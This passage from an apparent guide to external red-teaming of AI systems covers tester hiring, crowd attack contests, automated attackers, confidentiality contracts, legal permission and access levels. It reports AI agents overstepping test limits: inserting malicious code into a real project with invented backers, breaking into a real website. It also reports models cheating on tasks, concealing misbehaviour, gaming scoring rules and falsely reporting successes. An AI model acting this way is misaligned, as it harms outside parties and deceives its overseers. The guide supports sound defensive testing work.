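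The ten participants together found 49 different vulnerabilities, but nobody found more than 13. Most participants found the same two, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A host that hires a single tester, even an excellent one, should expect to miss most of what a larger group would find. Hiring three people with different habits seems better than hiring one excellent tester for three times as long, though the study did not test this directly.

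Testing a model on some subjects requires a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information. With nuclear weapons, even the questions can be secret, because asking a precise question about a weapon's design reveals which details matter, and marking the answer as correct confirms it. The testers therefore need clearance, their computers need approval, and any of the host's staff without clearance may learn only whether the model passed or failed. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. A new clearance can take many months, so in practice a host has to find people who already have one.

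### Pay and conflicts of interest

For a confidential test by a small team, a fixed fee is usually best. It gives testers little reason to exaggerate a finding or hide a week in which they found nothing, which the host needs to know about. Lin and colleagues paid each professional a flat $2,000. However, a fixed fee pays idle testers as much as diligent ones, so the letting-agent company's brief asks for a record of hours.

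Bounties and competitions pay for success instead, and people work toward whatever the prizes reward. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Competitors who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep shortening their attacks. Shorter attacks may interest a researcher, but a host would rather have competitors look for a second weakness.

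Testers can have conflicts of interest however they are paid. A testing firm may sell the filter it recommends, or may soften its conclusions in the hope of winning next year's contract. An academic may want a dramatic result to publish, and an expert may advise a competitor. These conflicts need not disqualify a tester, but the host should ask for a written declaration of them before granting access, and any published summary should mention what the tester declared.

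Early access creates a conflict of interest peculiar to this work. Testers may use a model months before the public does, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can give them an unfair advantage in research or business. A tester who runs a start-up could build a product around an ability that competitors do not know about yet. A host can reduce the advantage by inviting different people each time, giving access only for the weeks of the test, and asking testers to hold back related work until the release. However, the host then loses experienced testers and asks the rest to turn down work.

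### Harm to the testers

Testers who look for harmful output have to read or watch what they find. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, particularly to testers from marginalised groups, who may spend the day getting a model to insult them. They recommend that testers receive mental health support and fair pay, and that they give informed consent.

Few of the people interviewed for *Organization Matters* had such support. Most of their companies offered no formal help, and colleagues either looked after one another or kept quiet. One tester felt partly responsible for the mental harm to colleagues. Those who labelled violent or pornographic images and video described the heaviest strain. A woman at one company said that the men who checked AI-generated pornography had complained or left. She said managers had gradually given the work to women, whom they thought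 less likely to quit.

Nobody seems to have measured how often testers suffer lasting harm, but the precautions are cheap enough to take anyway. A host can tell applicants exactly what they may see, let them refuse a subject without losing the job, limit the hours spent on the worst material, and pay for counselling from someone outside the company. If automated tools can sort the material first, people need to see less of it, although someone still has to label the examples used to train those tools.

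### What crowds find

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public test of AI agents up to that time, held between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models for a share of $171,800. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, handling things like medical records and purchases. Some models had not yet been released, and the organisers hid every model's name so that participants could attack the unreleased ones without knowing it.

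More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model repeatedly broke its rules on every type of forbidden behaviour in the contest. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Software judged the entries first, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals.

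The crowd's attacks could also be reused. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful ones and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all of their rules within 10 to 100 tries.

Gray Swan ran a smaller follow-up with a harder goal, in which an attack usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in step with attempts until the end, so the crowd had not run out of attacks when the contest closed. (The organisers removed only exact duplicates, and many of the late successes may have been variations on early ones.)

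A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on these results. A public contest is therefore partly an expensive way for the host to identify people to hire. It is also a poor measure of how long a determined expert would need, because participants could switch to another model or scenario whenever they got bored or saw an easier prize.

The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights are public. They gave the British and American institutes all the results. They published 95 attacks on one openly available model, none of which worked on the closed commercial models.

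### People against automated attackers

All testers will use software, and that software increasingly runs without human help. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared people with automated attackers on the same targets. Two are the studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. The other two are *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), from the AI security company Dreadnode, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI.

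| Study | Targets | People | Automated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges on Dreadnode's own platform, with 1,674 users | Users working by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried | Users who automated at least part of the work solved 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 prompt-injection scenarios, from a contest with over 500 participants | Somebody succeeded in every scenario; the best person to try all 29 succeeded in 75% | An automated search succeeded in 69% |
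| Lin and colleagues | A university network with about 8,000 machines | Ten professionals made between 3 and 13 valid findings each | The best AI agent made 9 and came second overall |
| Wallace and colleagues | Scenarios from Gray Swan's follow-up contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target | About level with GPT-5.5 when that model got no feedback from the target | GPT-Red, a model trained to attack, did substantially better than the people |

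The 22-point gap that Mulla and colleagues found is probably too large. They did not assign users to methods, and people who can write a program to attack a chatbot are likely to be better attackers anyway. They also inferred the method from behaviour. Their first sorting labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so users who gave up after five minutes counted as manual failures. Manual attacks were still faster on some of the challenges that needed a creative idea.

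The comparison by Nasr and colleagues has the opposite bias. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search program got a single run of at most 800 tries. The program did respectably against individuals, beating two of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios and losing to the third by about two scenarios.

By July 2026 automated attackers had improved relative to human testers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack other models that were learning to resist it, using about as much computing power as the company uses for the equivalent stage of training its main models. Wallace and colleagues then gave it scenarios that people had attacked in the contest. Like the people, it could try its attacks on the target before submitting one. It had the advantage of having trained against OpenAI's models, but the result is still relevant because a real attacker could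 also practise on a commercial model. GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including getting an expensive item priced at 50 cents.

OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* was more critical of such tools, saying that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. GPT-Red does both less often, judging by the examples its developers inspected. They trained it against several models at once because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a single strategy.

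Eleven of the 15 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones they had, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. That was a reasonable opinion of the tools available to them, but it no longer applies to the best tools.

### What automated testing costs

Automated attack tools are fast. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85%. The tool labelled 232 findings as critical, and a person spending ten minutes on each would need almost a full working week to check them.

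AI attackers are cheap enough to run repeatedly, which matters because their results vary by chance. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs by AI attackers against one deliberately weak system. The most reliable model broke in completely in 85% of its runs, and a run costs well under a dollar. A host could pay for a hundred runs and report a success rate with a margin of error, but nobody could ask a human team to repeat a test that many times. The experiment provides little evidence about how well AI attackers find unknown weaknesses, since this target was known to be weak.

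How much an AI agent saves depends on which version is used and how the cost of human testers is measured. Lin and colleagues ran two versions of their agent, ARTEMIS, in a contest with 15 entrants. The cheaper version cost about $18 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for an American penetration tester's salary, but it came seventh and five of its 11 reports were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Salary understates what a client pays, however. The professionals in the study received $2,000 for about ten hours, more than twice the bill for the expensive version's full 16-hour run.

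A buyer should also ask whether a tool adapts to the system it is testing or only replays old attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time against attackers that adapted. One defence let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

Old attacks also become less useful as tests when developers train models to resist attack. Wallace and colleagues tried the human attacks from Gray Swan's follow-up contest on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help, and none succeeded. GPT-Red itself still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts, a weakness that a host testing only with the old attacks would have missed.

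### What is left for experts

As AI systems take over the search for working attacks, experts still have to decide what to search for. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red its scenarios and goals, and they note that people may find situations or classes of attack that it would miss. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise calls manual testing critical for discovering new kinds of attack. No study in the table measured this kind of discovery, because a contest on shared scenarios starts after someone has thought of them.

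A small experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much hints can help an AI agent. They gave the cheaper version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each one at least once, so it evidently had the technical skill but had failed to notice where to look. ARTEMIS also tended to report a minor flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals kept going to see how much further they could get. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a similar case from a hacking contest, in which a human team gave its AI system only the organisers' description and did no better than the teams with no humans.

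Hosts may be wasting some of this potential through poor instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions that people and AI agents receive. Those for people tend to focus on a particular field and often specify the expertise required, while those for agents more often ask for harm in general. Hosts have little reason to give an agent a vaguer brief than they would give a fraud expert.

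People also still have to check the results, which is a substantial job. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers sometimes learn to satisfy the scoring rule without achieving the goal, and that the AI models judging the results can be fooled too. ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. Someone also has to watch an agent that is attacking live systems, and Lin and colleagues had a person ready to stop theirs at any moment.

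Some of these gaps will have narrowed already. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025 and struggled with graphical interfaces, which made it miss a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But its reliance on text commands also let it break into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers failed to load the page. A host that can afford both people and agents should use both, at least while they miss different things.

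The letting-agent company could divide its three weeks of attacks accordingly. In the first week, the prompt-injection specialist would run an automated attacker overnight against the assistant's handling of email and web pages, using the planted passport scan and account number as proof of success. The web testers would likewise run an agent against a separate copy of the software, and check every report by hand. That would leave most of the next two weeks for attack routes not mentioned in the brief. The fraud expert would spend that time deciding which of the messages that got through would convince a real tenant.

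## Confidentiality agreements, legal permission and rules of engagement

The letting-agent company's testers should have two signed documents before they send their first email. The confidentiality agreement covers what they may later tell other people. The rules of engagement cover what they may attack and how, and are also proof that the host gave permission.

Companies usually keep their confidentiality agreements secret, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers.

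### What OpenAI's contracts allow

| Term | What it lets a tester do | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidential information** includes whatever the tester learns about OpenAI through the work, the tester's own results and the terms of the contract | Use all of it to carry out the test | Telling anyone else, even about the terms |
| **Exempt information** is already public, already known to the tester or lawfully obtained from someone else | Discuss it freely | Claiming prior knowledge without proof, or relying on a leak the tester caused |
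| **Rights to the results** either stay with the tester or come back from OpenAI as a licence, depending on the contract | Use the results for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication | Using them commercially |
| **Approval**: OpenAI must agree in writing before any publication | Publish what OpenAI approves | Publishing anything else, even to correct OpenAI's own summary |
| **Non-public models**: results are confidential if the public does not have that version of the model on the planned publication date | Publish more easily once that version is out | Publishing results from an unreleased version without permission |
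| **Time limit**: the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure | Discuss older information | Revealing trade secrets, for as long as they remain trade secrets |
| **Legal orders** | Disclose what a law or court requires | Doing so quietly, since the tester must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings |

These terms probably come from more than one contract. Most of the excerpts refer to a "supplier", but the one with the two-year limit refers to a "researcher" and a "receiving party". A tester who signs one version cannot assume that it includes the other's exceptions. For example, the researcher's version exempts published research results from confidentiality if they come from a model that anyone can use, while the supplier's version requires approval before any publication.

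Testers' results can stay confidential even after OpenAI releases a model, because testers often work on a different version from the one the public gets. It may be an early version, or a helpful-only model that OpenAI never intends to sell. The two-year limit will eventually end confidentiality for some of these results, but by then most customers will have moved on to a newer model.

None of the excerpts gives testers the right to report a finding to a regulator on their own initiative. Whistleblower laws may protect testers who do, but it is better to ask a lawyer about this before signing an agreement.

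### Can a host suppress a bad result?

OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpted terms do not limit it to those grounds. Accuracy can also be a matter of opinion. If a filter takes experts four days to bypass, the testers may sincerely call it easy to bypass and the host may sincerely disagree.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

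In the published report, METR wrote that it had caught the model cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore allowed at least some unfavourable findings to be published. This does not show how often hosts block reports, because the public rarely hears about blocked ones.

Lucas Sato of METR has listed what his organisation removed from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He says the cuts did not affect the conclusions. But such cuts can leave readers unable to check the reasoning. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR lists the assurances from OpenAI on which it relied, but for the assumptions behind its forecast, it discloses only that OpenAI shared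 confidential information about them.

Hosts have good reasons to read a report before it comes out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most powerful models, wants testers to receive only the information they need, and warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help attackers. METR agrees that developers may reasonably check reports for accidental leaks. Without this check, a host would probably show testers less. Testers also make mistakes, and the host is often the first to notice them.

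Critics object to the host's control over the whole process. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point to the conflict of interest when a company chooses its own auditors. Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. A company can correct its auditor's figures but is not supposed to veto the auditor's opinion.

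The hosts' reasons justify control over particular facts, such as how a classifier works, but not over the testers' conclusions, and a contract can separate the two. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came close to doing this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and decided which non-public facts it could print. The companies saw a draft one week before publication but had no right to approve the public report. METR also stated whether it had left out anything important to its conclusions.

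METR acknowledges that the arrangement still had weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR alone judged whether a cut was important enough to mention. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its choices. The later report on GPT-5.6 Sol was again subject to approval, so the better terms have not become standard.

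A tester who wants more protection could ask for these terms:

- The host may object only to named secrets and factual errors, and must give its reasons in writing.
- The host has 15 working days to object. If it does not reply, the testers may publish.
- The testers may state publicly that they disagree with the host's summary, or that the host removed something important, without revealing the secret itself.
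- If the host ends the test early, the testers may disclose that it took place and did not finish.
- A regulator receives the full report, including anything the host removes from the public version.

The last term would be the hardest to get, and it requires a regulator with secure storage and staff who understand the report. This term would make a misleading summary much riskier for the host, though it would not inform the public directly. A small company with no suitable regulator could send the full report to an outside auditor instead.

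### Why testers need permission

Attacking a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, even if the attacker means well. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and many violations are also crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows similar lawsuits and criminal charges against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works.

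Longpre and colleagues note that the first of these laws is complicated to apply to someone who tricks a model, but a company may still try. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Terms of service are a more ordinary obstacle. In 2024 most of the large developers prohibited jailbreaking, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning, the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures.

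A host can give permission only for systems it controls, so the letting-agent company's brief excludes the developer's computers, the cloud company's computers and the customers' mailboxes. The letting-agent company should therefore ask the model's developer for written consent and check the cloud company's rules on testing. Otherwise the developer might mistake the prompt-injection tests for abuse and suspend the letting-agent company's account, cutting off the 300 customers already using the assistant.

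Automated attackers make it harder to stay within permission, as two tests in July 2026 showed. *Incident Report* (2026) describes one in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI agents try to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what they were forbidden to do online. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI had permission to switch off some of the models' safeguards, but GitHub and the project's maintainers had not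 agreed to take part in a test.

OpenAI (2026) describes the other test, run by the security company Irregular. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The target's invented name happened to be the address of a real website. A model broke into that website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there.

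Both tests suggest two rules that a host can easily write down. An automated attacker's instructions should include the same limits that the human testers receive, and someone should check that no invented name or address belongs to a real organisation. Instructions are not enough to contain a capable agent, so the host also needs technical barriers.

### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

Hired testers work under a contract, but people who test a released model without an invitation depend on the developer's goodwill. Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer these uninvited testers a *safe harbour*, a public promise not to punish good-faith research.

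Under the legal part of the proposal, a developer agrees not to sue researchers, treats their research as authorised and waives any terms of service that prohibit it. Under the technical part, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, lets them appeal suspensions and restores accounts suspended by mistake. In return, researchers test only what is in scope, avoid harm to users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

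Criminals might pose as researchers to gain legal protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who misuses a flaw gets none. They also insist that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed at the time. Reviewing conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a developer may have to decide within minutes whether a stranger asking about nerve gas is a researcher. For such cases, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance.

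A company's promise also cannot bind a prosecutor. In some countries, generating certain images is illegal even for a test. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it defines that research as work on security flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council called for laws to explicitly cover research into bias, discrimination and harmful outputs.

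Progress since then has come mostly from companies. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the exact limits remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. It also reports that companies had unevenly kept a 2023 promise to the White House to encourage outside reports of flaws.

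In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from its terms of service and to support them if someone else brings a claim against them. It applies only to systems the company owns or controls, so the letting-agent company could adopt it for its own software but not for the model it rents. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne had earlier pressed the Justice Department to explain how the department's policy applies to AI.

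A safe harbour cannot replace a contract in a confidential test. It covers released systems but not access to secret ones, and the researcher must prove afterwards that they followed the rules.

### What the rules of engagement contain

Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the host and the testers. The host sets the scope, chooses which attackers to imitate and specifies what the testers must deliver. It gives them reasonable legal protection and lets them publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. It also settles who will notify other affected organisations and keeps the testers informed.

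The testers use their experience to improve the rules, then follow them. They report vulnerabilities in the agreed way and should consider following up if they hear nothing. They also have to demonstrate each weakness and make a fair case for its severity, while the host works with them on a repair. Testers who exaggerate break this arrangement, as does a host that ignores their report for six months.

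Here is what the letting-agent company's rules might contain. The details are invented, like those of the brief.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The testers may attack the assistant, the company's web software and the test accounts, all listed by address. Everything else is out of scope, including any system they discover along the way. |
| Permission | A director signs the rules. The consent of the model's developer and the cloud company is attached. |
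| Forbidden actions | The testers do not contact real tenants, seek out real customers' data or deliberately interrupt the service. They put the same limits in the instructions of any automated attacker. |
| Stop conditions | The testers stop if they see a real person's data, if a system outside the scope responds, if customers lose service or if they find signs of a real intruder. |
| Contacts | Two named managers answer the phone day and night, and either can stop the test. The company tells any affected outsider within 24 hours. |
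| Harmful outputs | The testers keep them in one encrypted folder and do not paste them into email, chat or other AI tools. |
| Deletion | The testers delete real people's data as soon as they have reported it, and everything else 30 days after the repairs pass a new test. They confirm this in writing. |
| Deadlines | The testers report a serious flaw by phone within four hours and deliver the full report in week six. The company replies within ten working days. The testers may publish after 90 days, subject to the confidentiality agreement. |

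The deadline for telling outsiders matters even when testers respond quickly to an incident. AISI contained its agents' activity within about an hour of discovering it, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed authorities including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. But OpenAI, whose model had taken two of the 19 actions, reports that AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the discovery. OpenAI has since announced a review of the terms it agrees with outside testers, including scope, internet access, password handling, stop conditions and incident reporting.

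A 90-day disclosure deadline is usually reasonable for a flaw that engineers can fix, but not for prompt injection, which has no complete repair. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such flaws may need longer deadlines and coordination between more organisations. But a deadline that the host can extend indefinitely would keep the public from learning about the most persistent weaknesses. The agreement could let testers publish a general description of the flaw after 90 days and withhold the working attack.

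The rules should also name the person who reports a flaw in the model to its developer. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that a flaw in a rented model can affect every company that builds on it, and that there is no settled rule for whom the finder should notify. The same flaw may also exist in a competitor's model. According to Sinha and colleagues, researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data from a model, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

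### Dangerous and classified findings

Some findings would help anyone who read them cause serious harm. The clearest examples are a working universal jailbreak and a model's correct answers about making a biological weapon. The usual time limits on confidentiality don't suit these findings. OpenAI's two-year limit exempts trade secrets, but a recipe for a pathogen may not be a trade secret, and it will be just as dangerous after two years. Dangerous findings therefore need their own clause with no automatic expiry.

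The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for dangerous details. In a summary of the post, AISI calls this "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold their findings about jailbreaks, as well as test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of models' training data.

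As few people as possible should know about a finding while it is secret. METR (2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality it uses. At the strictest, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by a code name such as "playful-panda". METR trains new staff by asking them awkward questions and keeps a log of slips. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting a secret in the title of a meeting, which then appears on the screen outside the room. It also includes confirming that METR does *not* have access to some model, since outsiders can work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

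These precautions limit what some of the best-informed people can contribute to public debate. METR has a sensible rule that its staff may not comment on AI developers based on non-public information, so they should avoid saying, for example, that no developer is close to a certain ability.

Copies of a dangerous finding could be limited to the testers who made it, the engineers fixing the flaw and the one person who keeps the host's archive. The testers would delete their copies once a new test had confirmed the fix. The host would keep one copy for testing later versions, and would decide every year whether it still needed that copy.

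If the testers delete everything, the host has the only evidence of what they found and could play down a bad result with little risk of contradiction. It would be safer for a regulator or another independent custodian to hold a sealed copy, at least when the finding affects the public.

The government determines who may hold classified information and for how long, and a private contract between the host and testers cannot override those decisions. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessors particularly useful for classified subjects because developers may lack the necessary data and expertise.

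If a tester without clearance gets an answer that might be classified, the tester should stop, make no copies and call the government contact named in the rules of engagement. Forwarding the answer to a colleague for a second opinion would spread it, and deleting it immediately might destroy something that officials need to examine. The host of any test that involves topics related to nuclear weapons should therefore agree on that contact before testing begins.

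## Giving access and containing the test

Once both sides have signed the agreements, the host opens accounts for the testers, sends them documents and chooses a version of the system for them to attack. More access helps the testers find more weaknesses but also gives them more to leak. The host must also keep the test from affecting anyone outside it. In the summer of 2026, AI models in at least three security tests acted against outside people or companies, though nobody running the tests intended this.

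### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside testers. Each level covers what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | What testers can use | What they can learn | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Inputs, outputs and basic documents | Jailbreaks, dangerous answers and other failures visible from outside | A minor update or a low-risk model |
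| AL2, grey-box | Also some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and substantial documents about training and safeguards | How close the model came to a different answer, and where the developer's own tests left gaps | A model much more capable than the last one |
| AL3, white-box | Also the full internals, including the weights, and comprehensive documents | What happens inside the model when it fails, and whether further training brings out a hidden ability | A leap in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

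Grey-box access helps testers account for randomness in a model's responses. A tester who sees only the responses cannot tell from ten refusals in a row whether the model always refuses or complies 5% of the time. Access to the model's output probabilities may let the tester tell after a single attempt.

Reading the model's written reasoning can also show testers that a conclusion based only on its answers is too confident. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead the developer to remove an ability or block the release. The model answered correctly anyway, so its answers gave little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test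 in 52% of the samples, compared with none in a control condition.

Definitions of the access levels vary. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) as white-box access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, borrow the same three levels but count fine-tuning as grey-box access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" may or may not include fine-tuning, so it is safer to list each type of access in the contract.

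Testers also need time. Developers have given them anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days, and Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with only a few days can run attacks they have already prepared but have little time to design new ones for the model they are testing.

When the testers use AI agents, the computing budget also affects the results. In one AISI test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words that the model reads or writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so AISI had not found the model's limit.

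### The case against black-box tests

Outside testers often get only black-box access. Stephen Casper, also one of Charnock's co-authors, and others argued against relying on it in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument: testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions shape which ones they choose. Testers who do not know how the developer designed the model may also misidentify the cause of a failure.

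Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in French. The cause might be the model's training, or a filter that works only in English. A black-box tester may wrongly blame the training, and the developer could then spend a month retraining the model without fixing the filter.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to see a model's internals and information about its training and filters. Charnock and colleagues cite later research in which testers who could see a model's internal state attacked it more effectively than testers who could only send queries.

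The argument matters most when black-box testers find nothing, because the model may be robust or they may not have tried the right input. Testers who could see everything and still found nothing would provide much better evidence of robustness. When black-box testers do find a weakness, they have proved that it exists, and deeper access would mainly help to explain it.

But a host doesn't always need an audit of the whole model. The letting-agent company wants to know whether a stranger with three days and free tools can get a passport scan out of a mailbox, which is roughly what a black-box test measures. It would still be sensible to show the testers more if the company can do so safely, because the testers have only three weeks and real attackers can keep trying for years.

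### Choosing the version

Testing an early version of the model leaves time to fix flaws, but the developer will keep changing the model, and some of the results may no longer apply when customers get it. Testing the final version avoids this problem but may reveal flaws only a few days before the launch. A developer who can do both should have the testers start on an early version and repeat their best attacks on the final one.

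Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on the claim the host wants to test. A capability evaluation needs a helpful-only model, or at least one with the classifiers switched off, while a test of the safeguards needs them set up as they will be for customers. OpenAI recommends that every report state which kind of claim the test supports and describe the model, its settings, its tools and its safeguards. Without this description, a reader could mistake a result from a model without safeguards for a flaw in the product.

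Charnock and colleagues point out that when testing starts only after release, the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, limits on the number of requests may prevent testers from collecting enough attempts, and harm may already have occurred. But testers outside the company can't count on earlier access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even AISI has no power to compel it and depends on developers' goodwill. Kelly (2026) reported that September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that OpenAI and Anthropic might not let AISI test their new models.

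A model can also change during a test. The letting-agent company rents its model, and if the supplier updates it in week four, the testers' attacks may stop working even though nobody has repaired anything. The company should ask for a fixed version that stays available until the testers have checked the repairs. Stable access also lets other people repeat the result and prevents the developer from picking out its best runs, which is why Charnock and colleagues want outside testers to have it.

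### What a finding depended on

Deep access saves time. A tester who can read the assistant's standing instructions may find a gap in an hour that would take someone without that access weeks. But the fraudster in the company's brief has not read them, so a report that doesn't mention the tester's access will make the attack look easier than it is.

Each finding therefore needs to list both the access the testers used to discover the weakness and the access an attacker would need to exploit it. These can be very different, as in the following invented findings about the letting agents' assistant.

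| Finding | Access used to discover it | Access needed to exploit it | What the director can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gets the assistant to send out the planted passport scan | The assistant's standing instructions | The ability to send an email | A stranger could do this, but would probably need longer to find it |
| A web page gets the assistant to use the planted account number | A copy of the assistant with its web filter off | A way past the filter, which the testers did not find | The filter is the only barrier, so the company should not rely on it alone |
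| One customer can read another's email | The source code | An ordinary paid account | The company must fix this before release |

To fill in the third column, testers repeat the attack without the extra privileges. Ideally, a colleague who has not seen the internal documents does this, because someone who has read the assistant's instructions cannot forget them. If the team has no time to repeat an attack, the report should state that nobody knows whether it works from outside.

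A host should not dismiss a finding just because it depended on privileged access, since real attackers may gain similar access. Standing instructions leak, employees sometimes turn dishonest, and filters fail. If the developer has published the model's weights, every attacker has white-box access to the model itself.

OpenAI warns that testing safeguards with too small a budget can miss an attack, while too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe the attack is. A host should therefore ask how much effort and money each attack took, and compare that with the resources the threat model assumes an attacker has.

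### RUSI's seven risks

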